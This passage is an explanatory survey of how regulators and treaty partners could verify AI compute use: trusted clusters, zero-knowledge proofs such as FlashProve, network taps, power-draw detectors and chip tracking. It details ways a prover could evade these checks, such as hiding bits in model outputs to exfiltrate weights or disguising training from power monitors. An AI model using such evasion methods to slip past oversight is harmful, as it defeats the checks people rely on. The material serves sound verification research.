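Jia and colleagues reduce the exposure somewhat by letting the developer withhold its data until the verifier has chosen which segments to check, but the verifier still gets the weights. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a customer could have two competing AI companies audit each other, though each would see the other's model.

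Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only fingerprints of its data and weights. It later loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which checks them against the fingerprints, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. Baker and colleagues also rely on small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They list two open problems: building these clusters, and detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

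The cluster also has to be large enough to recompute the chosen segment. Choi and colleagues suggest keeping the cluster small by shortening the segment. The developer reruns the segment on its own chips, saving more checkpoints along the way, and the verifier picks one of the shorter segments between checkpoints. They repeat this until the segment is short enough for the verifier to check.

A trusted execution environment could replace the cluster for smaller jobs. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer pays a company to adapt a private model and reruns blocks of the training inside such an environment, which lets the customer check the work without seeing the model. The blocks don't depend on each other, so several machines can check them at once. But this approach has the same weaknesses as attestation, because the company has to trust that a customer with physical access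 to the machine can't break into it. With a cryptographic proof that hides the data and weights, the company wouldn't have to hand them over.

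## Can zero-knowledge proofs check training or use without revealing secrets?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without handing over the weights, data or code that recomputation requires. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. It can then prove, for example, that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question, and the verifier learns nothing else about the model.

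Such a proof has to be sound, meaning that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. It also has to hide the prover's secrets, such as a model's weights. Cryptographers consider the weights hidden if someone without them could have made up messages that look just like the prover's, because then the real messages can't reveal anything about the weights.

### From a model to equations

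Running a language model is a very long calculation, which the proof breaks into small equations such as "this value is the product of those two". All values are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. Mathematicians call this number system a finite field. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. The prover runs the calculation and commits to every value in it, including the intermediate ones.
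2. The verifier picks a random number r.
3. The two sides combine all the equations into one. If e1, e2, e3 and so on are the errors in the equations (left side minus right side), the combined equation is e1 + r × e2 + r^2 × e3 + … = 0.
4. The prover shows that its committed values satisfy the combined equation. Further random challenges reduce this to a claim about a few values, so the verifier doesn't have to read them all.

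If every equation holds, all the errors are zero and so is their sum. If any equation is false, only a few values of r make the sum zero. Suppose p is 13 and two equations have errors of 3 and 10. The sum 3 + 10r is zero only when r = 1, so the false calculation passes one time in 13. With 1,000 equations and a p of about two billion, a false calculation passes at most about once in two million tries, and repeating the check lowers the odds further.

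The prover can also compute r by hashing its commitments, as in Wesolowski's time proof, so the verifier needs only the finished proof. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

### Why AI arithmetic fits badly

Finite-field arithmetic is exact, while AI chips round almost every result. Equations can describe rounding, but awkwardly. For example, to round 1,234 down to a multiple of 100, the prover must supply a quotient q and a remainder s such that 1,234 = 100 × q + s, and prove that s is between 0 and 99.

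Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove what the converted model would have done. The converted model usually gives the same answer as the original. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that when two possible next words have nearly equal scores, the two versions may produce different words, and an honest provider then can't prove its own answer. Even the failure to produce a proof can leak a little information about the hidden calculation.

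Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which are hard to express using only addition and multiplication. One solution is a table that lists every possible input with its output. For a function of a single 16-bit number, the table needs only 65,536 entries.

The size of the computation is a bigger problem. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that checking one multiplication and addition exactly as a GPU does them takes about 90 equations. Checking one of the many matrix multiplications in Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5 × 10^13 equations. At the proving speed the paper assumes, this would keep 1,024 GPUs busy for about 14 hours.

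Freivalds' random check avoids most of this work, but it requires exact arithmetic. So far, this limits it to proofs about a whole-number version of the model, rather than the rounded arithmetic the GPU actually performs. Cryptographers are looking for proofs that tolerate small errors, for example in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

### FlashProve

Proving a model's use has become much faster. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the 2024 system ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports proving a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes.

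In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently tell whether a routing service has secretly replaced the model they asked for. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each reply.

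FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second on a single H100. The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

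The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the prompt as well as the reply, and it depends on proving 24 requests together. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds for proving a single new token after a 1,024-token prompt, so even a one-word answer to a long question takes a long time to prove.

However, Song says the GPU-time comparison is with prefill, the fast stage in which a model reads text all at once. Writing text one token at a time takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead for a long reply should be less than 72-fold.

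FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), far too few for a long document. It also proves only the output of a whole-number version of the model. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Still, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a verification workshop, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

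### Missing equations

A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the listed equations hold. Programmers have sometimes left out a necessary equation, which lets a prover satisfy the rest with false values. In the rounding example, if they forgot to require that s be between 0 and 99, the prover could choose any q and set s to balance the equation. The verifier would accept the proof and see nothing unusual.

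FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such mistakes with Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They used it to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It agreed with the fast verifier intended for everyday use on every test proof. Constantin reports that Anthropic wanted these guarantees partly because its AI model Claude had helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

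However, Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A bug in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking only a random sample of the calculation. The provider runs its model as usual, in floating-point arithmetic, and records the intermediate results. It later proves that the sampled pieces are correct to within the expected rounding error.

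At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation for every reply and still pass. A provider that switched to a cheaper model would probably fail, because it would get almost every piece wrong. Reducing the allowance to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song also excludes some unusual cheats designed around the system's own checks, which a government might well try. One of them might avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt.

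The system is also still slow. One version took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song had not yet shown that this version keeps the weights secret.

If the weights are already public, a proof can take much less computation. In Merbaum and colleagues' system, a server does the large matrix multiplications, while the user's computer checks them with random tests and does the remaining calculations itself. A laptop could produce 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from the same 400-billion-parameter Llama model, with almost no extra work for the server. But the method relies on calculations that anyone can do in advance from the public weights, so it doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep its model secret.

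### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than use, partly because each step includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published Kaizen, a proof of training for neural networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits it with improving how proofs of many successive steps are combined. A verifier wants one proof for the whole run because a separate proof for each of a million steps would be hard to handle.

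The University of Waterloo group reported that proving each update took one minute for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, a million updates would take almost two years, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times larger than that network. A later system, VeriLoRA, handles models with 13 billion parameters at about 250 seconds per step, but it only covers a light form of fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a more recent attempt at proofs of training for language models. Baker and colleagues had estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

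Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that sampling could avoid most of this cost. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the chips continually commit to intermediate results. Devices on the network record fingerprints of the messages between machines.
3. The verifier chooses a training step and some random values within it.
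4. The developer reruns the step on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones.

The network records stop a developer from inventing a consistent set of commitments for training that never happened. The proof also covers the GPU's actual arithmetic, including its rounding. Checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix would almost certainly reveal errors in 1% of the matrix, but would usually miss errors in only a few entries.

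For Llama 3.1 405B, each sampled training step would involve an estimated 2.6 × 10^13 equations. At the assumed proving speed, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove one step, so the developer could prove about 100 steps a month. Training overhead would be roughly 2–10%, mostly from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable.

The proofs could also include a running total of FLOP. Each proof would add the operations for its step and confirm that the total was still below a limit such as 10^25. This is close to what a compute threshold requires, but the total covers only the declared training procedure, not anything else the chips did.

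The word "possible" in the paper's title is optimistic, because the costs are estimates for a system that nobody has built and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done for even a million-parameter language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

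The verifier would also have to match the messages on the network to the values in the model, and distinguish cheating from the hundreds of random hardware errors that a large run may contain. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it excludes much of current frontier training. The estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on coordinated progress on all these problems.

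### Proving one token in a billion

Even a very slow proof may be practical if the prover needs it for only a few outputs. In an informal 2026 analysis using tiny models, proving one output token took over a million times as long as producing it. A data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could still prove one token in a billion.

Chips secretly training a model could exchange updates disguised as ordinary output. To detect this, the data centre could commit to all its outputs, and the verifier could then choose one token in a billion at random to check with a zero-knowledge proof. The chance of catching at least one false token is about 63% after a billion false tokens and 95% after three billion. A billion tokens can hide only a few gigabytes of information, which one researcher considered too little to worry about. Another researcher, who had dismissed such proofs because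 they required too much computation, agreed that failing to consider sampling had been an oversight.

Each token depends on all the text before it, and specialists in the discussion said that the prover would have to cover that text too. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, this could multiply the work by about 10,000. The author replied that the prover could commit to the intermediate results the model stores for earlier tokens and prove only the latest step.

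But a false step could then hide information in the stored results as well as in the token. For one large model, the stored results come to roughly 30 kilobytes per token, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. The author still thought this was tolerable. A full update to a trillion-parameter model is about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and ordinary training needs many thousands of updates. However, some training methods compress their updates and exchange them only occasionally, so 30 terabytes would support much more training.

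FlashProve makes the argument more convincing for short requests. With 0.1% of its computing, a data centre could prove about one request in 72,000, so a cheat would have a 95% chance of being caught after about 216,000 false requests. Even at 1,024 tokens each, those requests would carry less than a gigabyte. Whole-number proofs leave a small gap, because a cheat can choose between tokens with nearly equal scores. In the informal analysis, this choice could hide about 0.3 bits of information per token, perhaps a tenth of what a token normally carries.

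### A correct calculation on unknown chips

A valid proof shows that a calculation is correct, but not which chips did it. Song states that the proof shows the provider has a valid record of the calculation, whichever GPU produced it. The proof would be equally valid whether a developer ran the model on declared chips in one country or undeclared chips in another.

The proof also doesn't show how many operations the prover performed in total. The developer may have repeated the calculation ten times, and the proof omits discarded training runs, as a training record does.

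Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips serve only approved models. FlashProve could confirm that the replies it covers came from an approved model. But a developer could use those replies to train a secret model on other chips, without offering any proofs of that training.

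## Can a remote check show that no other computing took place?

Completeness, the claim that the prover has declared all its computing, is the hardest claim to support because the prover can't produce a record or proof of computing that never happened.

The prover may have run undeclared work on chips the verifier knows about, or it may have chips the verifier doesn't know about. With known chips, the verifier at least knows which buildings to watch.

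For declared chips, the verifier could compare the work it has confirmed by recomputation with the most the chips could have done, but low utilisation leaves a large gap between the two. Baker and colleagues also warn that a prover could make this gap look smaller by overstating how much computing its declared work required. A tamper-proof FLOP counter on each chip would help, but nobody has a working prototype. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the data and electricity that enter or leave the site.

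### Fingerprinting the traffic

A secretly trained model is of little use if nobody can get it out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing network taps, devices that intercept data, on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The check works as follows:

1. The taps hash all the traffic in batches and send the verifier only the fingerprints.
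2. The prover stores the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later picks a fingerprint, and the prover sends the data behind it to a secure facility, together with the inputs that led to it.
4. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that the result has the same fingerprint.

If the prover had sent out a secret model, no declared work would reproduce that traffic, so the prover would fail any challenge that checked it.

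Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, let the prover see everything the verifier receives and confirm that it contains only fingerprints. The device also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because the spare fields and the timing could otherwise carry hidden messages.

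The fingerprints could themselves reveal secrets. If each one covered a single token, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for matches. Each fingerprint therefore has to cover more text, and about ten tokens would be enough.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover with 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would have to store about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, even assuming very wasteful data formats.

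The design relies on all outgoing data passing through the taps, and whoever guards the building must ensure this. It also limits what leaves the site but not what the chips compute, so a secret computation with a very short answer could still be worth running. Nobody has yet tested the full device on real hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

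### How much can hide in a model's replies?

The biggest leak in this design is the AI model's output. Rounding differences force the verifier to tolerate some mismatches when it reruns the model, and a cheater can use that tolerance to hide a message in the output.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much information a prover could still hide in a model's replies. For one model with 30 billion parameters, checking the replies by rerunning them reduced the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs can produce 400 million tokens a second, so the leak would amount to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover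 controls every reply.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes exact reruns, which would remove most of the leak because the prover could no longer blame a mismatch on noise.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes how a verifier can limit the amount of unexplained information that leaks out. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to that traffic. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well.

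Information theory gives a natural way to score the predictions. If the permitted computation gave a token probability p, the token contains

log2(1/p)

bits of unexplained information. A token with a probability of 1/2 leaves one bit unexplained, one with a probability of 99% leaves about 0.015 bits, and one that the computation predicts with certainty leaves none. The total for all the outputs limits how much the prover could have smuggled out. Few remote methods give an upper bound of any kind, though this one applies to information and not to FLOP.

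The paper describes three ways to recompute the outputs without exposing secrets: the prover can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. It sketches a plan for a prototype but doesn't report testing one.

### Slowing the links between machines

A verifier could also try to make secret training impractical. When many machines train one large model together, they have to exchange corrections to the weights at every step, while machines that answer customers' questions exchange little data with each other.

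*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Training would require each machine to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes per step, or roughly 100 gigabytes per second. A unit of 72 GPUs serving customers needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. A bandwidth limit between these two rates would hamper training but allow ordinary use.

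One experiment tested a proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second on traffic between machines, using two machines with two A100s each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between them on average, while text generation sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, which left little room under the limit, and video generation sent less than image generation. Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading, and the verifier would have to stop the prover from abusing it.

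The main threat is low-communication training, in which each machine trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. In the experiment, this reduced the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second would take more than a day, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit was still effective. But their model had only 8 billion parameters, and training methods keep improving. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full update at one byte per parameter would take over 11 days to send, although compression could shorten this. Regular memory wipes would make such training even harder.

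A limit on communication between racks does not prevent training inside one rack. This matters less for large models, since a rack of 72 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 11 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Racks of newer chips are faster, so the verifier would have to redo the calculation for each chip generation.

The prototype measured traffic with software on the prover's own machines. That is fine for an experiment, but a rival state would want to enforce the limit with hardware it could inspect.

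### Measuring the power supply

Electricity use also gives clues about what chips are doing, and a sensor can measure it without relying on the prover's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours, using a Rogowski coil (a loop that fits around a cable). During this time, the GPU trained models, ran them, or sat idle.

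Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to permitted work only, which was idling and running declared models. It flags anything that doesn't resemble this work, so the verifier doesn't need examples of prohibited training or have to guess how a cheat might disguise it. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

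These results are impressive, but if 100,000 GPUs each had a sensor with that error rate, the verifier would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day.

The method also depends on a complete and uncorrupted reference recording of the permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the failure is obvious. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the failure can go unnoticed. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training and raise no false alarms on declared work. The verifier therefore needs another way to confirm what the GPU was doing during the recording.

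A single power meter for the whole site would be much simpler to install than a sensor on every GPU. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It found at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, it caught at least 87% of runs over a day, and in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93–267% more compute. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

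These methods identify what kind of work the chips are doing. Measuring how much work they do is harder, as the same three researchers found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In their model,

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. One joule could therefore power anywhere from about 50 billion to more than a trillion operations.

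With a power meter and a check on the declared number format, the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a pessimistic limit, but the researchers demonstrated a way to hide 0.41 times the declared capacity. They lowered the limit to 0.059 by adding several more assumptions, including that the verifier could observe the chip's clock speed, but there is no deployable method for doing that.

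Even a fraction of 0.059 is a lot of computing in a big data centre. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days, and 5.9% of that is about 1.5 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU's threshold. This estimate assumes that a result for single A100s would hold for a whole site, which nobody has shown.

### Guarding the instruments

All of these methods need instruments that someone installs and guards on site. In practice, the operator has to let somebody in to measure the electrical current, because the coil has to go around the cable that supplies the GPU, although Kimpson describes these measurements as possible without the operator's cooperation. Someone also has to check that the building has no unmonitored cables or radio transmitters, and come back if a seal breaks.

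The instruments can therefore replace repeated inspections, but not all physical access.

### Chips that nobody declared

To find undeclared chips, the verifier has to follow chips from the factory or search for the places that house them.

Tracking new chips is the easier task because so few companies make the parts. TSMC dominates processor manufacturing, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site would be technically sufficient. They set aside the legal and commercial obstacles, which are considerable.

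Records of existing chips are less complete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for very large facilities.

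Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s. The clearest sign is the cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because they use the same kinds of cooling as hospitals and hotels. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller ones.

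Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. At 40% utilisation, a site equal to 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one equal to 100,000 could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

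A hidden site may be easiest to find during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case and finds that a working underwater data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection completely. Satellites would be much more likely to spot its construction or maintenance, if someone was watching the shipyards and cable-laying vessels.

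### Searching the power grid

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, would let people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asked whether American electricity data could reveal sites this small.

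Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 typical American households. Most businesses use far more power by day than by night, so a load this high and steady would stand out on a separate meter. In one sample of buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had a load that steady.

Electricity companies have found secret users of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The electricity company compared the power leaving its substations with the amounts on customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

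Chips inside a much larger electricity user's premises are harder to spot. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 H100s. The verifier would then have to inspect sites at random. If k of N possible sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of missing every hidden site is about

(1 − n/N)^k

A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasted two years would need about 131 such sites. Visiting 5,300 of the 235,000 would leave a 5% chance of missing them all. Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites:

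| Size of training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. In Parshall's worst case, where chips can be hidden within even larger electricity users, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 40,000 inspections. Parshall's estimates all assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

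The estimates also assume that the verifier can trust the meters and that the chips use power from the grid. Both assumptions are reasonable when a government is policing its own territory, but a treaty partner would have to rely on readings from the government it suspected, and that government might have an off-grid power supply. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly.

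### Spies, leaks and deterrence

People are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart include spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews among the methods that a verifier could use within a year. Parshall estimates that a training run divided among 130 sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians just for repairs. Electricians and building staff might also notice the equipment. A single small site would have fewer people who could reveal it.

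A verifier doesn't have to be certain of catching a cheat, as long as the risk is high enough to put the cheat off. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational party cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a secret model equals the penalty, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance has to be 95%, and at 99 times it has to be 99%. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections, but a government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals might cheat even with a 99% chance of being caught.

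## Which methods would a regulator or a treaty partner be able to rely on?

A domestic regulator can demand records, question employees and punish lies. A treaty partner can do little of this without the other state's permission, and that state may forge any evidence it controls. The other state will also suspect inspectors of spying, often with good reason.

A method can work well for a regulator and be nearly useless to a treaty partner. A company that sent its own government forged attestation reports would risk prosecution, and would need every employee who knew to stay silent. Under a treaty, the government itself might order the forgery and prosecute anyone who revealed it.

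### A regulator at home

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four verification methods: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it did, and whistleblower protection. A regulator can start with audits, ordinary records and whistleblowers, none of which need new technology.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level methods on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The top category includes cloud companies' billing and usage records. It also includes programs that identify what kind of job a customer's chips are doing, but only if the customer cooperates. These programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who disguises the work. Identity checks on large cloud customers need only a little more development. A customer can get around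 them by splitting its computing among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

Legal powers matter because voluntary access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact the public version, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic also didn't let METR assess how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer.

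Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but this access would be voluntary and the company could withdraw it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with domestic regulation and extending it to other countries later. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. A domestic scheme would let engineers find faults in the equipment before a false alarm could cause a diplomatic crisis.

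### Four positions on trust between rivals

Researchers disagree about whether two hostile states should rely on features built into chips, separate instruments, cryptographic proofs, or on-site inspectors.

The case for built-in features is that they could give the most detailed evidence with the fewest visits. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and some are already common because companies want them for security. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today on a limited scale for work that isn't very sensitive. For extremely sensitive work, it says data centres would need serious investment in security. The main objection is that both states have to trust the chip, but one of them often has power over the company that made it.

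In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya looks for a way to verify compute without any chip that both sides trust. The working paper assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to cheat, and that the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal the prover's secrets.

The design combines network taps with random reruns, which take place in an isolated facility on the prover's site. Each side uses processors it trusts and cross-checks the other's results. The only parts both sides need to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic and which both can take apart.

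The argument for this approach is that nobody knows how to prove that a complicated chip has no back door. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also wants equipment that engineers could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, for under 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally under 1%.

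Cankaya's design requires guarding the building and continuously monitoring who enters, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also check random samples of the equipment. The design relies on other methods to find undeclared data centres.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement without technical verification is just a declaration, and that zero-knowledge proofs could provide that verification without revealing a model. Cankaya's working paper treats such proofs as a replacement for recomputation if they mature, so Cankaya and Peigné-Lefebvre's group disagree mostly about when that will happen. Even then, someone has to connect the proof to particular chips, and the training scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose needs recording devices on the network to do this.

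Supporters of inspection think a first agreement doesn't need any of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Many companies already record their employees' screens and log every experiment, so inspectors would mostly need permission to see those records.

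One objection is that this gives a rival the company's secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal those secrets, because staff change jobs, share breakthroughs on internal chat and can be bribed or coerced. That may be true of many company secrets, but a government that suspects some have been stolen may still refuse to hand over the rest. It would be even less willing to open a classified military laboratory.

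AI Frontiers cites nuclear disarmament as a precedent. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. This supports the claim that rivals can accept intrusive visits. It is a weaker precedent for protecting secrets, because an inspector who reads a company's code and work logs could learn how to build its model, whereas one who counts warheads doesn't learn how to build them.

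A shutdown would avoid this problem, because an inspector can confirm that a chip has no power without learning anything about the model it used to run. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for a global treaty that halts development before AI surpasses humans, on the grounds that such a system would threaten people everywhere. But *If you can't trust, then verify* points out that AI, like nuclear power, has great benefits as well as risks, so states will probably want to allow some uses and restrict others, and they would then need to know what the chips are doing.

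| Approach | Who may touch the hardware? | Whose chips must the verifier trust? | What might leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in attestation | The chip maker, and perhaps inspectors who check seals | The chip maker's | Chip identities and software versions |
| Independent instruments | Installers, guards and inspectors from both sides | Only its own | A little through the reported results, more if the isolated facility fails |
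| Cryptographic proof | In principle nobody, though proposals for training add network recorders | Only its own, to check the proof | Very little, if the proof system has no mistakes |
| Inspection of companies | Inspectors from the rival state | None, but it relies on the company's logs | Code, training methods and internal messages |
| Shutdown | Inspectors who confirm that the chips are off | None | The number and location of chips |

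### When an alarm is ambiguous

Cankaya's design can work even if cheating remains possible, because a state that wants to appear compliant has to avoid detection every time it cheats. This favours the verifier, as long as being caught has consequences.

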